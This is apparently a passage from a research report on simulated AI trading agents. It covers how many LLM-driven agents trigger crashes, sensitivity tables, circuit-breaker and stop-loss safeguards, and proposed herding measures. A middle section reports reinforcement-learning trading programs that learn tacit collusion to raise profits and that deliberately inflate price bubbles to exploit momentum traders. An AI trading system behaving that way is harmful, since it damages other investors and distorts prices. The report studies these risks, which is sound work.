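|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 200 | 32% |
| 300 | 94% |

Gemini agents caused a crash in 58% of runs with 600 agents and 92% with 800. Luna agents made no difference at any number.

The trading rates explain the threshold. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. The outside seller sells 200 shares a second, so without the agents the price settles about $2.50 below $100. A $5 fall needs 400 shares a second of selling, so the agents must supply the other 200. Each agent decides once every four minutes, so 160 agents selling 300 shares each time would be enough. The simulation needs somewhat more than 160 because not every DeepSeek agent sells.

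Wang and Saxena's other simulations confirm how much the result depends on the market's design.

| Change to the simulation | Average deepest fall without agents | With 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| Price impact halved | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Price impact doubled | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| Price impact does not rise when prices swing | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Value traders half as active | 5.1% | 18.0% |
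| Value traders twice as active | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Agents decide every minute | 2.6% | 24.2% |
| Each agent decides on its own schedule | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Agents follow a mixture of the three models | 2.6% | 4.9% |

The activity of value traders matters even more than price impact. Doubling their activity kept 400 agents from turning the sell-off into a crash in the average run. The standard market resembles a thinly traded share, in which selling $12 million of stock in ten minutes lowers the price noticeably. In separate simulations of a false headline, it took about 1,500 agents to crash a market five times as deep. That is only about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to own the same share and make decisions like those of a single model.

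The threshold is also uncertain because Wang and Saxena had only nine answers from each model for each market situation. When they drew different samples from those answers, the crash rate ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents.

Mixing the models reduced the damage because a third of the agents then followed Luna, which did not sell. Kohli's result on providers differs because his agents had the same selling rules whichever model advised them. Using several models helps only to the extent that they react differently when prices fall.

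Changing the agents' instructions can remove that difference. When Wang and Saxena told Luna agents to act as five types of investor, the momentum traders among them sold as prices fell. With 400 agents, the sell-off became a crash in every run, whereas it never had with the original instructions.

The best safeguards in these simulations stopped agents from trading, either by freezing new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall or by barring an agent once it had lost 3%. With both in place, the agents no longer deepened the sell-off. Stop-loss orders, a more familiar safeguard that sells a position once its loss reaches a set amount, caused the share price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their limit. The same feedback loop occurred in August 2007, but with borrowing rather than loss limits forcing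 the sales.

US exchanges pause trading in a share when its price stays too far from its recent average, but this rule did little to reduce the sell-off in the simulation. The agents sold over several minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

### Algorithms that profit from trend-followers

The agents in these simulations lost money by selling at low prices. AI traders might also push prices away from value because doing so is profitable. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology study this possibility using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favor those that have produced better results.

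*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the trading program used in these simulations, which keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation and updates it after every trade. If the program expected $10 from buying after good news but earned $20, and it gives new experience a weight of 10%, the new estimate is $11. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

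In their first study, several programs that had information about an asset's value traded against noise traders and a market maker. Without communicating, the programs often traded less aggressively than they would have under competition, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. When noise was fairly low, they learned that trading too much would lead the others to do the same. When noise was very high, a few bad results led them to avoid aggressive trading. Goldstein calls the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

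The second study used programs that could plan ahead and added momentum traders. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. The programs buy until the price reaches $115, and momentum traders, who see only the rise, buy and push it to $125. The programs then sell to them as the price falls back to $110. At its peak, the price had risen two and a half times as far as the news justified.

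The programs exploit other people's feedback trading, and their own buying makes it stronger. This behaviour is neither herding nor a shared mistake, because the programs have accurate information about the share's value. Better information about value would therefore not prevent it.

Such a plan is hard to sustain. Once the price is far above value, each program gains by selling before the others, and if the bubble never grows large, the others have little profit to withhold from a program that sold early. Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that the programs nevertheless learned to coordinate when momentum trading was strong. In a market with few momentum traders, programs using the same strategy would lack buyers.

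Goldstein argues that such experiments are good evidence about real markets because AI programs, unlike people, cannot tell a laboratory from a real market. But what the programs learn also depends on the simulated market, which the researchers designed. In a real market, momentum traders who kept losing to the programs might give up, new competitors might arrive, and a strategy learned over many repetitions might stop working. Goldstein also points out that nobody has data on which real traders use which algorithms, so researchers cannot yet check the results against market records.

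### What live markets have yet to show

The same lack of data affects the study of herding. The November 2026 survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny's herding measure to agents trading live, and none that measured the correlation between such agents' positions. Most of the evidence on how agents affect one another comes from logs of simulated markets. In one simulation with up to 1,000 agents, optimistic beliefs spread until they produced a bubble.

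Public contests between trading agents use real money, but they involve too few agents to show what thousands would do. A single firm could not measure herding across the market either, because it sees only its own clients' orders.

Kohli proposes a way for a regulator to measure herding without seeing any client's orders. Each firm would add up its clients' trades and report only the total, and the regulator would combine the totals. Suppose 1,000 clients each buy or sell one unit. If they decide independently, purchases and sales usually differ by about 32. If they typically differ by 300, the clients are behaving like about 11 independent investors (1,000² divided by 300²).

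Kohli tested a related warning measure in 240 simulated markets. It combines the size of the swings in total AI orders with market volatility and price impact. In markets that Kohli had not used to calibrate it, the measure's value in the first half of a simulation predicted 56% of the variation in severe falls in the second half. The AI share of the market predicted 23%, and the concentration of model providers predicted none of it. Kohli cautions that regulators would have to recalibrate the measure once they had data on real AI trading.
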